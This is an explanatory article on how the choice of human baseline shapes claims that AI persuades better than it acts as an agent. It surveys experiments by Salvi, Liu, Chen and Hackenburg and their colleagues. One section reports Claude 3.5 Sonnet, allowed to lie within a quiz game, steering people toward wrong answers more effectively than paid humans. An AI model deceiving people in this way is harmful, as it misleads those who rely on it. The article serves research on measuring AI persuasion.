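# Human baselines in comparisons of AI persuasion and AI agency

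## The claim that AI persuades better than it acts, and the baselines behind it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, which researchers compare with an AI system's score. A score of 62 on an unfamiliar test means almost nothing until the reader learns that accountants average 70 on it, or that passers-by average 15. Research on AI persuasion and research on AI agency both rely heavily on such baselines. Persuasion research measures how far a text or conversation changes what people believe or do. Agency is the capacity of an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps by itself. A model working this way is called an agent.

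People who compare results on AI persuasion and AI agency often conclude that AI models already persuade at least as well as humans but still fall short of them as agents. This apparent difference is the persuasion-agency gap. It may come partly from AI's abilities and partly from whom each study uses as its human baseline, such as an online survey worker paid £12 an hour in one study and a researcher who had recently worked at Google DeepMind in another.

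### Where the claim comes from

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early and explicit version of this claim in a social media post on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have some very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported it for Fox News the following week.

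Altman's sentence is narrower than the claim now associated with it. He predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive before general intelligence, which is not the same as agency, since a model might reason well about any subject and still fail at a forty-step task. He also didn't say which humans "superhuman" AI would surpass. A month earlier, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) had cited a New Yorker profile in which he compared artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a "median human". Within a few weeks, then, he had used two different human baselines for closely related ideas. The summary of a live interview from October 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), lists among its topics why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover.

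In an academic paper from the same year, *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) instead asked who would gain persuasive power as AI spread, and what personalised persuasion at scale might do to public debate. One of their cases shows how hard it can be to separate persuasion from action. Cicero, a system from Meta, placed first in an eight-game online tournament of the strategy game Diplomacy against 21 human players. It negotiated with people in private messages and planned its moves around what it expected them to do. Cicero persuaded in order to act, so its final ranking doesn't show which it did better.

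### How each field gets its number

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion studies with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first study, each persuadee (the person whose view was measured) rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the stance again.

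The persuasive effect of a group of persuaders is the average final rating among the people they talked to, minus the average among people in the control chats, adjusted statistically for each person's starting view and for the issue. If the control group averages 50 and the other group averages 55, the effect is 5 percentage points (pp) on the agreement scale. This does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Individual ratings vary for many reasons, so a single conversation is weak evidence of persuasion, and the effect is measured across the group. On this measure, AI's effect was 8.2 pp larger than that of a representative sample of online workers. The first half of the claim, that AI is good at persuading, rests on results like this.

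In an agent evaluation, the evaluators give an agent a set of tasks, tools, and a budget of time or computing power, let it work without help, and check the result. The most common score is the share of tasks that the agent completes. The human baseline can be measured in very different ways. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, the evaluators hired 24 baseliners, people who attempt the tasks for comparison with the AI, and gave them the same budget for each task as the AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. It reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

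Some human baselines are assumed without testing anyone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with humans on several benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks for agents. The human baseline for TheAgentCompany is 100% because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. That assumption is sensible for competent staff but demanding, since real employees given a long list of errands do not complete every one correctly.

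### The mismatch argument

The suspicion that the two halves of the claim rest on different humans can be set out as an argument.

1. In many persuasion experiments the human persuaders are laypeople, meaning people with no selected or trained skill in the task, who write short texts for modest pay. (Empirical.)
2. In many agent evaluations the human side consists of specialists working at length on tasks from their own field. (Empirical.)
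3. Specialists outscore laypeople, both at persuading and at the tasks set for agents. (Empirical.)
4. An AI's lead over humans is its score minus theirs, so the lead shrinks when stronger people set the human score. (True by definition.)
5. Two such leads reveal which ability is further along only if comparable people stand behind both. (A rule of method, open to dispute but not to experiment.)

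Conclusion: the persuasion-agency gap, as usually stated, is wider than it would be with the same kind of human on both sides.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If champion debaters shifted opinions no further than survey workers do, the mismatch in baselines would still exist but would not affect the persuasion result. Premises 1 and 2 generalise about whole literatures and have important exceptions. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, and some agent benchmarks have used ordinary members of the public.

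A defender of the gap can accept all five premises and concede very little, because the conclusion doesn't say how large the effect is. Matching the human baselines might remove a tenth of the gap, or it might reverse it. The result may also depend on how the baselines are matched. Comparing the AI with experts in the persuasion studies lowers its lead there, while comparing it with laypeople in the agent evaluations raises its lead there, and the two changes may differ in size. The argument also doesn't cover differences unrelated to skill, such as how fast the AI is allowed to write or how long the task lasts.

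### What goes into a baseline

The most visible choice in designing a human baseline is the reference class, the group of people the baseline represents. Researchers also choose how much to pay those people, how much time they get, which tools they may use, what they know beforehand, how to combine the results of several people, and what counts as a good result. The table compares two of the human groups in the persuasion study with the experts in *TasteVal*.

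| Choice | Laypeople persuading | Elite debaters persuading | Experts doing research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 132 online workers, representative of the UK | 56 debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a major international competition | 24 people with research experience directly related to their task |
| Incentives | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | £30 an hour; top prizes of £250 to £1,000; a bonus per conversation | Payment for preparation |
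| Prior context | None | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research | 4–16 paid hours of reading, then a short literature review |
| Time and tools | Text chat of up to ten turns | Text chat of up to ten turns | Shared compute and time budgets; the same coding model (Opus 4.8); no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments |
| Combining rule | Average over the group | Average over the group | Best human attempt on each task |
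| Score | Shift in agreement against a control | Shift in agreement against a control | Result on the task |

Even within a single persuasion study, the debaters differed from the laypeople in pay, advance notice and preparation as well as skill. Hackenburg and colleagues did this on purpose, to give their strongest humans the best chance against the AI. The difference between the two groups' results therefore reflects all four factors, and the comparison can't show how much of it is due to skill.

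The rule for combining several people's attempts into one baseline gets less attention than it deserves. Taking the best attempt per task sets a higher bar than averaging the same people's attempts. Suppose each of two experts has an even chance of solving a task, independently of the other. Their average success rate is 50%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. With three experts it is 87.5%. For scores that follow a bell curve, the better of two random attempts is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. At least two experts attempted each *TasteVal* task and the best attempt became the baseline, whereas the debaters' figure is an average. Best attempts suit a question about the most that experts can do, but it is hard to put an error bar on a maximum, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*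 when they consider testing AI against the top scorer in a human sample.

The comparison also depends on which AI model is tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in academic evaluations with the most capable model publicly available at the time. Across 12,668 papers, the median shortfall was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model ability, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the abstracts nonetheless stated conclusions about "AI" in general. If a persuasion study tested a current model and an agent study tested an old one, AI would appear better at persuading than at acting even if both studies used the same people as the human baseline.

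### What a review of 115 baselines found

*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic study of human baselines, argues that they need more rigor and transparency. It draws on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a baseline, and condenses the recommendations into a checklist. Wei, Paskov and colleagues applied the checklist to 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and agents. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm statements about differences between human and AI performance, including many claims of "superhuman" results.

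In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Kevin Wei, list the main failings from that review: small samples or samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. A convenience sample of graduate students may perform far better or far worse than the "human" in the headline. If people answered an easier subset of the questions, the gap between their scores and the model's reflects difficulty as well as ability. Without an error bar, readers can't tell whether a lead is due to chance.

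After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a later checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, a developer who uses a human baseline should describe the sample and how the evaluators recruited it, give the human performance statistics, state any differences between the human and AI tests, and explain how the evaluators elicited the human performance. A developer without a baseline should say why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. Elicitation matters because bored, rushed or confused people score low, which makes the AI look better just as much as a real lack of skill would.

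*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions, shows how imprecise a comparison can be when the human sample is small. Its best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, based on a human distribution drawn from five people. The 95% interval, which accounts for the small human sample, the limited number of questions and the variation between runs, ran from the 86th to the 100th percentile. That is still a strong result, but a weaker one in the same analysis, with a best estimate at the 53rd percentile, had an interval from 0 to 91, which is compatible with almost any level of human performance.

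### Which humans should count

Better reporting would tell readers which humans an evaluator used as a baseline, but it would not settle which ones evaluators should use. Two Google DeepMind proposals with some authors in common suggest different answers to that question.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out "Levels of AGI", which rank systems by performance. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. The comparison includes only adults with the relevant skill, so a system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The lowest level, "Emerging", instead uses an unskilled human as the standard, so the comparison group changes between the first level and the second.

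Burnell and colleagues propose a different baseline for their 2026 framework, which divides intelligence into ten cognitive faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the AI and a large, demographically representative sample of adults the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The adults would have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

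The two standards may nearly agree on persuasion, but they differ on agency. Almost every adult has tried to talk somebody into something, so a generous reader of "adults who possess the relevant skill" would include nearly everyone in the persuasion baseline. Few adults can debug a large program, so the same reader would include only programmers in a software baseline. One reasonable rule, applied evenly, can therefore produce a lay baseline for persuasion and a specialist baseline for software. The mismatch need not come from carelessness or a wish to make AI look good at one thing and bad at another. A strict reader could answer that persuasion is a skill too, and that canvassers and debaters are the people who have it.

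The representative sample removes the asymmetry but creates another problem. Most secondary-school graduates would presumably fail most professional software tasks, so even a mediocre coding agent would outperform nearly all of them and count as "superhuman" in a sense irrelevant to employers. Burnell and colleagues designed their sample for broad cognitive faculties and treat tests of real deployment separately, so this problem limits where others can use the sample more than it reveals a flaw in the proposal.

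*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different standard, a "well-educated adult", while Romero and colleagues want to calibrate test items against the entire world population, using language models to extrapolate from existing samples. This variety gives some force to the complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that definitions of AGI as better-than-human performance leave "human" unspecified, and that their apparent success depends on an unstated choice of a favourable reference class.

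### Margin and baseline share

Two small formulas make the effect of the reference class measurable. The margin is the AI's lead over one named human baseline on one measure:

margin = AI score − baseline score

The baseline share is the fraction of the AI's margin over laypeople that vanishes when experts take their place:

baseline share = (margin over laypeople − margin over experts) ÷ margin over laypeople

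The AI's score appears in both margins and cancels in the numerator. What remains there is simply how much better experts are than laypeople:

baseline share = (expert score − layperson score) ÷ (AI score − layperson score)

A share of 0 means the experts did no better than the laypeople, so the choice of humans made no difference. A share of 1 means the experts tied with the AI, and a share above 1 means they beat it. The measure makes sense only where the AI leads the laypeople, and it becomes unreliable when that lead is small. If the lead is 2 points, give or take 1.5, the share is too imprecise to be of much use.

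The baseline share has no units because it is a ratio of two differences on the same scale. This makes it useful for comparing persuasion with agency, since margins in percentage points of agreement can't be subtracted from margins in tasks completed. However, the share still changes if the scale is transformed nonlinearly. If laypeople score 1, experts 10 and an AI 100, the share is 9/99, or about 9%, on the original scale, but 50% on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step.

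In a hypothetical example, an AI takes two tests, each scored from 0 to 100. In the first it tries to change strangers' minds about a planning dispute, and in the second it closes a small company's monthly accounts.

| Invented scores | Laypeople | Experts | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading strangers | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Closing the accounts | 40 | 70 | 55 |

The rows are identical. Suppose the persuasion researchers recruited laypeople and the accounting researchers recruited accountants. The first team reports a margin of +15 and the word "superhuman"; the second reports −15 and "subhuman". A reader who puts the two papers together sees a gap of 30 points between the AI's powers of persuasion and its powers of action, and every point of it comes from recruitment. Had the teams swapped recruitment plans, the AI would have become a brilliant bookkeeper with no way with people. (The layperson's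 40 on the accounts is generous. It keeps the rows equal, so that only the reference class moves.)

Matching the people still leaves the scale to choose. Here is a second invented AI, measured this time against a single group of people on both tests:

| Invented scores | AI | Human average | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (shift in pp) | 9 | 3 | +6 | 3.0 |
| Agent tasks (% completed) | 60 | 50 | +10 | 1.2 |

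The AI's lead is larger on the agent tasks when measured as a difference, if unlike units can be compared at all, but much larger on persuasion when measured as a ratio. Its percentile depends on the spread of human scores, which the table doesn't give. If human scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 for persuasion and 20 for the tasks, the AI is at about the 98th percentile for persuasion and the 69th for the tasks. With standard deviations of 12 and 5, those percentiles are swapped, even though the AI's scores and the human averages are unchanged. Percentiles also compress the top of the range, so outperforming 99 people in 100 and outperforming 9,999 in 10,000 differ by less than one percentile point. On the kind of logarithmic scale that Romero and colleagues favour, which measures how rare a success is in the population, the second result is twice as high as the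 first if each level represents a factor of ten.

Published work already mixes these scales. Hackenburg and colleagues report attitude change as a difference and charitable donations as a ratio, a reasonable choice for each outcome. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on algorithm-engineering contests, o4-mini-high's contest rating placed it in the top 11.8% of human competitors. The benchmark's developers argued that this rating probably overstated the model's skill, because its results were distributed quite differently from those of humans with similar ratings. They preferred to look at average performance and the whole distribution. The model also tended to do better in short contests than in long ones, so its standing against the same population of competitors depended on contest length.

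## Who AI persuaders have usually been compared with

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) averaged the results of experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. They searched five databases up to 22 May 2025, found 112 distinct records, and kept seven studies that compared the two directly and reported enough statistics. These studies had 17,422 participants in total and gave 12 estimates of AI's advantage or disadvantage. The average, which gave more weight to the more precise estimates, was close to zero.

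They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which is the AI's average result minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of individual results and slightly reduced to correct for small samples. A positive g means the AI did better on average. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If individual results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.02 means that a random person who met the AI persuader would score higher than a random person who met the human one about 50.6% of the time. The top of the interval corresponds to 52.6%.

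The pooled result showed no AI advantage on average, which matters for the mismatch argument because there was no average advantage for a weak baseline to inflate. The result therefore can't be used to calculate a baseline share. Weak human persuaders could still have made the AI look better by turning what would have been a human lead into a draw.

The average also combines very different results. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76% of the variation among the 12 estimates was beyond what sampling error would produce, so AI probably led in some settings and trailed in others. The models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the average is a poor guide to later models.

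### Who wrote or spoke for the humans

Every study listed by Hölbling and colleagues recruited its participants through an online platform (Prolific, MTurk or Lucid). These participants were the people being persuaded, and the persuaders were a more mixed group.

Some studies did not use lay writers. *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak et al., 2023) compared GPT-3's vaccination messages with those of a public health authority, and people rated GPT-3's as more effective, according to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025). *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) used real propaganda, and GPT-3 was almost as persuasive as the professional propagandists, according to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024). *A Framework to Assess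 the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) used a teacher's video in one experiment and real campaign advertisements in another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used campaign advertisements again with newer AI models, but it appeared too late to be included in the meta-analysis.

The human persuaders were Prolific workers in Liu and colleagues' study and in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The two remaining studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) and *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024), compared AI texts with texts by human writers. Hölbling and colleagues do not record those writers' backgrounds.

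| Study | Estimates in the meta-analysis | Human side | Pay for success | Human format | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karinshak and colleagues | 2 | Public health authority | None; agency messages | Text under 200 words | GPT-3 | AI's messages rated more effective |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 1 | Professional propagandists | None; real propaganda | Text under 200 words | GPT-3 | AI close to the propagandists |
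| Bai and colleagues | 2 | Writers of unrecorded background | Not recorded | Text under 200 words | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | About equal |
| Chu and Liu | 2 | Writers of unrecorded background | Not recorded | Story of 200–500 words | GPT-4 | AI did not outperform |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Prolific workers | None; flat $3.15 | Typed debate of 10 minutes | GPT-4 | AI ahead when given personal data; otherwise no clear difference |
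| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 1 | A teacher | None; existing video | 3-minute video | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No difference |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 1 | Political campaigns | None; existing ads | 30–60 second video ad | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No AI advantage |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | Prolific workers | Money when the persuadee chose the assigned answer | Typed chat, about 14 words per question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI ahead |
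| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 0 (too recent) | Political campaigns | None; existing ads | 30–60 second video ad | Four models from 2025 | AI ahead |

Five of the 12 estimates compare AI with agency messages, propaganda, campaign ads, or a video that Chen and colleagues picked because it had worked well in an earlier experiment. Three compare it with Prolific workers, and the writers are unrecorded for the other four. The first premise of the mismatch argument, that persuasion studies use laypeople writing short texts for modest pay, therefore describes between three and seven of the 12 estimates, depending on how many of the unrecorded writers were laypeople.

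However, the humans' skill varied with the format they used. A person conversed live with the persuadee in only three of the estimates, the same three that used Prolific workers. The health authority, the propagandists and the campaigns were represented only by fixed texts or videos, which could not be adapted to a persuadee's objections. None of the seven studies compared an AI with a skilled human persuader in live conversation, but later experiments with competitive debaters did.

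This overlap also undermines the meta-analysis's explanation of why results differed. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included format, topic and AI model. Relative to humans, AI did about half a standard deviation worse in one-shot messages than in interactive exchanges, and the three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. But they estimated six coefficients from 12 data points, and they warn that the model may be overfitted. Their table of studies also lists both of Chen and colleagues' estimates as interactive, although only the AI interacted and the human side was a video. The table shows five interactive estimates, but their analysis of format counts four. These problems don't affect I² or the pooled average, but the claim that dialogue favours AI needs better evidence.

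### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. The debates followed a simplified competitive format, with four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterward, participants rated their agreement again. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

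The baseline was one person debating another without personal data about them. Compared with that, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% interval, 26.0% to 160.7%). That increase turns even odds into 1.812 to 1, a probability of 64.4%, which is how often GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent, excluding ties.

Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over people was 21.9%, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%, which is compatible with anything from a modest human lead to a large AI lead. People given personal data did not do detectably better than people without it.

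Salvi and colleagues had also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The correct P value was 0.07 instead of 0.04, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. GPT-4 with personal data still clearly beat the human debaters, but the experiment can't show that the personal data were the reason.

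The human persuaders were ordinary participants. They earned $3.15 for roughly 16 minutes however well they argued, and each took part in only one debate, so they had no chance to practise. Many had to defend a view they didn't hold. To check whether this explained the result, Salvi and colleagues looked only at debates in which the human persuader happened to believe the assigned side. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive, and its estimated advantage was larger, though the sample was much smaller. Salvi and colleagues also discarded 13 debates with empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, which will have raised the human baseline a little, and 20 with signs of plagiarism or AI use.

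GPT-4 did not have the AI's usual advantage in length, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage and the human debaters wrote more. The time limit may still have disadvantaged the humans, especially those who had to read a profile of their opponent and work out how to use it in the same few minutes.

The human debaters seem to have persuaded hardly anyone. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to finish more attached to the side they had argued. Salvi and colleagues suggest in their 2024 working paper that people may partly have talked themselves into their assigned position, since they wrote their own case before reading the other side's. No control group wrote a case without facing an opponent, so the experiment ranks the persuaders without measuring how much any of them persuaded people. It would be rash to call an AI's persuasion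 superhuman because it beat a human baseline near or below zero.

Participants also recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. People may concede more easily when no human gets the satisfaction of winning, or they may have taken good arguments as a sign of AI. Adjusting for what participants believed about their opponent lowered GPT-4's advantage only from 81.2% to 70.2%. Salvi and colleagues proposed comparing AI with competitive debaters, campaign workers and public communicators next.

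### Claude against persuaders with money at stake

One objection to paying human debaters a flat fee is that it gives them no reason to try. Liu and colleagues argued that unmotivated humans may exaggerate the AI's advantage, so they paid human persuaders when the other person chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. They also paid the other person for correct answers, which gave that person a reason to resist bad advice.

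Their first experiment had 1,242 participants from Prolific. Of these, 354 became persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions included ordinary trivia, forecasts such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day, and questions with an invented decoy, such as whether New Zealand or "New Tasmania" lies south-east of Australia. On each question, the persuader was told to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong answer. The compliance rate is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing.

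| Persuader's aim | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.5% | 59.9% | +7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | +10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

The overall percentages understate how much more persuasive Claude was than the paid humans. With two answers and a randomly chosen direction, a quiz taker who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time. Measured from 50%, the paid humans raised compliance by about 10 points and Claude by about 17.5, so Claude's effect was nearly 1.8 times theirs.

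The AI's lead in standard deviations can look moderate or slight depending on the unit of analysis, even against the same human persuaders. It is about 0.38 based on the spread of quiz takers' compliance rates over ten questions, but only about 0.16 if each answer counts as a separate yes or no, because single answers vary much more than averages of ten. Hölbling and colleagues record the study's outcome as a yes-or-no proportion.

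Claude's lead over human persuaders held up better when they were misleading people. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers got right. Claude's lead in persuading people towards right answers shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its lead in persuading them towards wrong answers stayed close to 10 points. Quiz takers averaged 70.2% correct when working alone, 62.4% with misleading advice from humans and 55.1% with misleading advice from Claude. A person's score for misleading people probably reflects some reluctance to deceive a stranger as well as skill at it. Claude's instructions explicitly allowed lying within the game.

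Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that Claude's advantage extended to people with a financial incentive to persuade. The bonus addressed motivation but not skill, since the human persuaders still came from a survey platform and weren't selected for persuasive ability. The experiment also had no group of unpaid persuaders, so it can't show how much the bonus increased effort, or whether the flat-fee debaters in the GPT-4 experiment had been slacking.

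The money also could not make people type faster. Human persuaders wrote about 14 words per question and Claude wrote about 70, even though its prompt asked for short, casual messages. Claude's lead narrowed as the quiz went on.

A second experiment makes the result look more specific to Claude. Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared. Compliance was 62.6% for DeepSeek and 59.3% for humans, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). When persuaders argued for wrong answers, compliance was higher for DeepSeek, at 34.7% compared with 28.2% for humans. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human persuaders came from an earlier sample. Still, it suggests that in early 2025, whether "AI" beat motivated laypeople depended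 partly on which company's model researchers tested.

### Ratings in place of changed minds

AI companies ran their own persuasion tests in 2024. OpenAI classed its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion, but Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on how persuasive the model's messages seemed to raters. They cite research finding that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how much it changes attitudes. If so, an AI could score above a human baseline on such ratings while changing fewer minds than the humans did.

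The objection also applies to the meta-analysis, because both estimates from Karinshak and colleagues' vaccination study used perceived effectiveness as the outcome. The comparison in which early AI appeared to beat a professional body is therefore among the weakest evidence of persuasion. It would be a mistake to cite it against the dialogue experiments as proof that strong human persuaders made no difference.

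Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024) avoided this problem. Its researchers asked people how strongly they supported a claim, such as that colleges should not pay their athletes, then showed them an argument by a human or an AI and asked again. According to Liu and colleagues, the study provided evidence that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. Chen and colleagues accept that it measured real attitude change but find the human comparison hard to trust. Duplicate participants were far more common among people who read human arguments than among those who read AI arguments. The analysis also compared human and AI arguments across claims instead of within each claim, so differences in how hard it was to persuade people of each claim could be mistaken for differences between writers.

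### From a tie with campaign ads to a lead

Chen and colleagues' work from 2025 and 2026 comes closest to keeping the human baseline constant while the AI models improve. The first experiment in the 2025 paper had 5,198 participants. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who excelled at school but couldn't afford college. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also argued that such students should pay the lower tuition that state residents pay. On a five-point index of support for immigrants' access to benefits, the chatbot and the video produced similar shifts, of 0.363 and 0.349 points. Five weeks later the shifts were smaller but still similar, at 0.206 and 0.196.

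Because three minutes is long for a political ad, Chen and colleagues worried that the video overstated what human campaigns achieve. Their second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with actual ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The ads raised the share of people supporting each policy by practically the same amount as the chatbot, and they did slightly better on the five-point scale (by 0.059 points, p = 0.018).

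In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran another comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and 12,988 participants, and this time the AI was more persuasive. On tuition for undocumented students, the four models raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. Grok 4, the weakest of the four on this issue, raised it by 18.8 points.

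In the minimum-wage comparison, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the ad. Chen and colleagues therefore used the ad's effect from their 2025 study, 9.7 points, and reweighted it to match the new participants, lowering it to 5.9. The models averaged 13.6 points, more than either figure for the ad, so the reweighting affects only the size of the AI lead.

Weaker human material probably doesn't explain the change. On the tuition question, human material shifted support by about 13 points in the first 2025 experiment and by 13.5 in the August one, while AI's effect rose from about 13 points to 20. The human material did differ, though, with a teacher's video in the first experiment and an ad in the second.

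It is harder to say how much of the gain came from better models, because the chats changed too. The chatbot wrote a median of 281 words per conversation in the 2025 experiment with ads and 614 in August. The earlier prompts drew on training materials for persuasive conversations and included instructions to build rapport and listen actively. The later instructions were either just to persuade or to rely on information. The prompt alone can change a result by several points. The information prompt seemed to help some models slightly, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

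Campaign ads are also an imperfect stand-in for expert persuaders. Professionals make them, but an ad lasts a minute at most and can't respond to the viewer, whereas the median chatbot conversation lasted seven turns. Chen and colleagues chose ads because they wanted to know whether chatbots might outdo existing campaign practice, and ads are the right comparison for that question. They are less useful for judging whether AI persuades better than skilled people do.

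In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people, without a human condition. One reason they gave was that the August models "had already surpassed human performance". The humans in that comparison had spoken on video for no more than a minute and could not hear the people they were addressing.

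## AI against debaters, canvassers and other skilled persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in live conversation, repeating one persuasion task with groups ranging from unselected survey workers to champion debaters. Because the task stayed the same while the human persuaders became more skilled, the experiments show how much of AI's lead depends on which humans it is compared with.

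### One task, five groups of people

In the first three of the four experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten stances on UK policy. Each attitude rating, from 0 to 100, was the average of the persuadee's answers to three questions. The two sides took strict turns typing. The persuadee could leave after the second turn, and the chat closed automatically if either side went silent for four minutes. Nobody told persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

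The control group had a non-political chat with an AI. This active control accounts for any change in attitude that comes simply from spending 15 minutes with a chatbot and answering the same questions twice.

The human persuaders came in five groups.

- **Random laypeople.** These were the 132 survey workers described earlier, who had no preparation.
- **Selected laypeople.** To find ordinary people with a talent for persuasion, the researchers ran a four-round online tournament with 1,154 entrants. The experiment used 87 of them, or about one in thirteen, who competed for a tiered pool of cash prizes. The tournament was their only practice, and they learned nothing from it except whether they had advanced.
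- **Elite debaters.** Besides their three weeks' notice and paid research time, the 56 debaters each held about five practice conversations with real survey participants, roughly an hour and a half in total. They got no feedback on how persuasive they had been.
- **Coached elite debaters.** In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their own past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments.
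- **Professional canvassers.** For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, whose median career total was around 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople.

The chat may have held the humans back because they couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so a debater with eight hours of research had to retype it every time. Campaign staff who text voters for a living can paste in prepared answers, so these baselines may somewhat understate how persuasive the same people would be at work.

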